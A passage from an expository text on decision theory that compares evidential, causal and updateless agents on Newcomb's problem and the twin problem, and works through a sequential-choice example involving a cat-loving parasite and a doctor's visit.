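The other theories require evidence that researchers know how to collect. For an evidential agent, they can watch similar agents and record what happens to them. For a causal agent, they can assign acts at random, as long as the predictor can't foresee the assignment. For an updateless causal agent, they can assign policies at random. But MacDermott and colleagues know of no experiment that would reveal the effects of a logical intervention, even in principle.

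The objection affects the twin problem, where cooperation depends on a logical intervention on the policy. It doesn't affect the $990,000 in Newcomb's problem, because a physical intervention is enough to change the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues suggest updateless evidential decision theory as a probable substitute. It gives the same answers in all three problems and requires only observation.

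### Several decisions in a row

Everitt and colleagues extend evidential and causal decision theory to agents that act repeatedly. A hidden state, such as the contents of a box or an undetected illness, can influence both the agent's acts and what it observes. An evidential agent can condition either on its next act or on its whole policy, including what it would do in situations that may never arise, and the two methods can lead to different choices. Everitt and colleagues prove that for a causal agent, intervening on the next act and intervening on the whole policy always give the same prediction of the next observation. Once an intervention sets the later acts, they are no longer evidence about the hidden state, and they come too late to affect the next observation.

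This result is compatible with the gap between $11,000 and $990,000 in Newcomb's problem, because the two papers define intervening on a policy differently. Everitt and colleagues set each act to whatever the policy prescribes, which leaves the prediction unchanged. MacDermott and colleagues set the node that causes both the acts and the prediction.

Everitt and colleagues show how the two evidential versions differ with an example in which a parasite makes people fond of cats. Half of all agents carry it. Given the chance to pet a kitten, 80% of infected agents and 20% of healthy ones do so. The illness lowers an agent's utility by 10, and petting raises it by 1. An agent can first see a doctor, who cures any infection, but the visit lowers utility by 4. Among agents who skip the doctor, healthy ones always meet a kitten and infected ones meet one 20% of the time.

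Both evidential agents would refuse to pet a kitten, since petting is evidence of infection. The agent that conditions only on its next act goes to the doctor, because it values the visit at −4 and skipping it at −4.3. The agent that conditions on its whole policy also treats its future refusal to pet the kitten as evidence that it is healthy. This raises the value of skipping the doctor to −3.5, so the agent stays at home.

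The second figure depends on how the formal model treats agents that meet no kitten. They still make a meaningless second choice, which matches the policy half of the time. Without that choice, every infected agent that met no kitten would count as having followed the policy of never petting. Skipping the doctor would then be worth −5.1, and the agent would go to the doctor. If we treat the policy as a disposition, meaning what the agent would do if it met a kitten, only 20% of agents with that disposition are infected. Skipping the doctor is then worth −2, and the agent stays at home.
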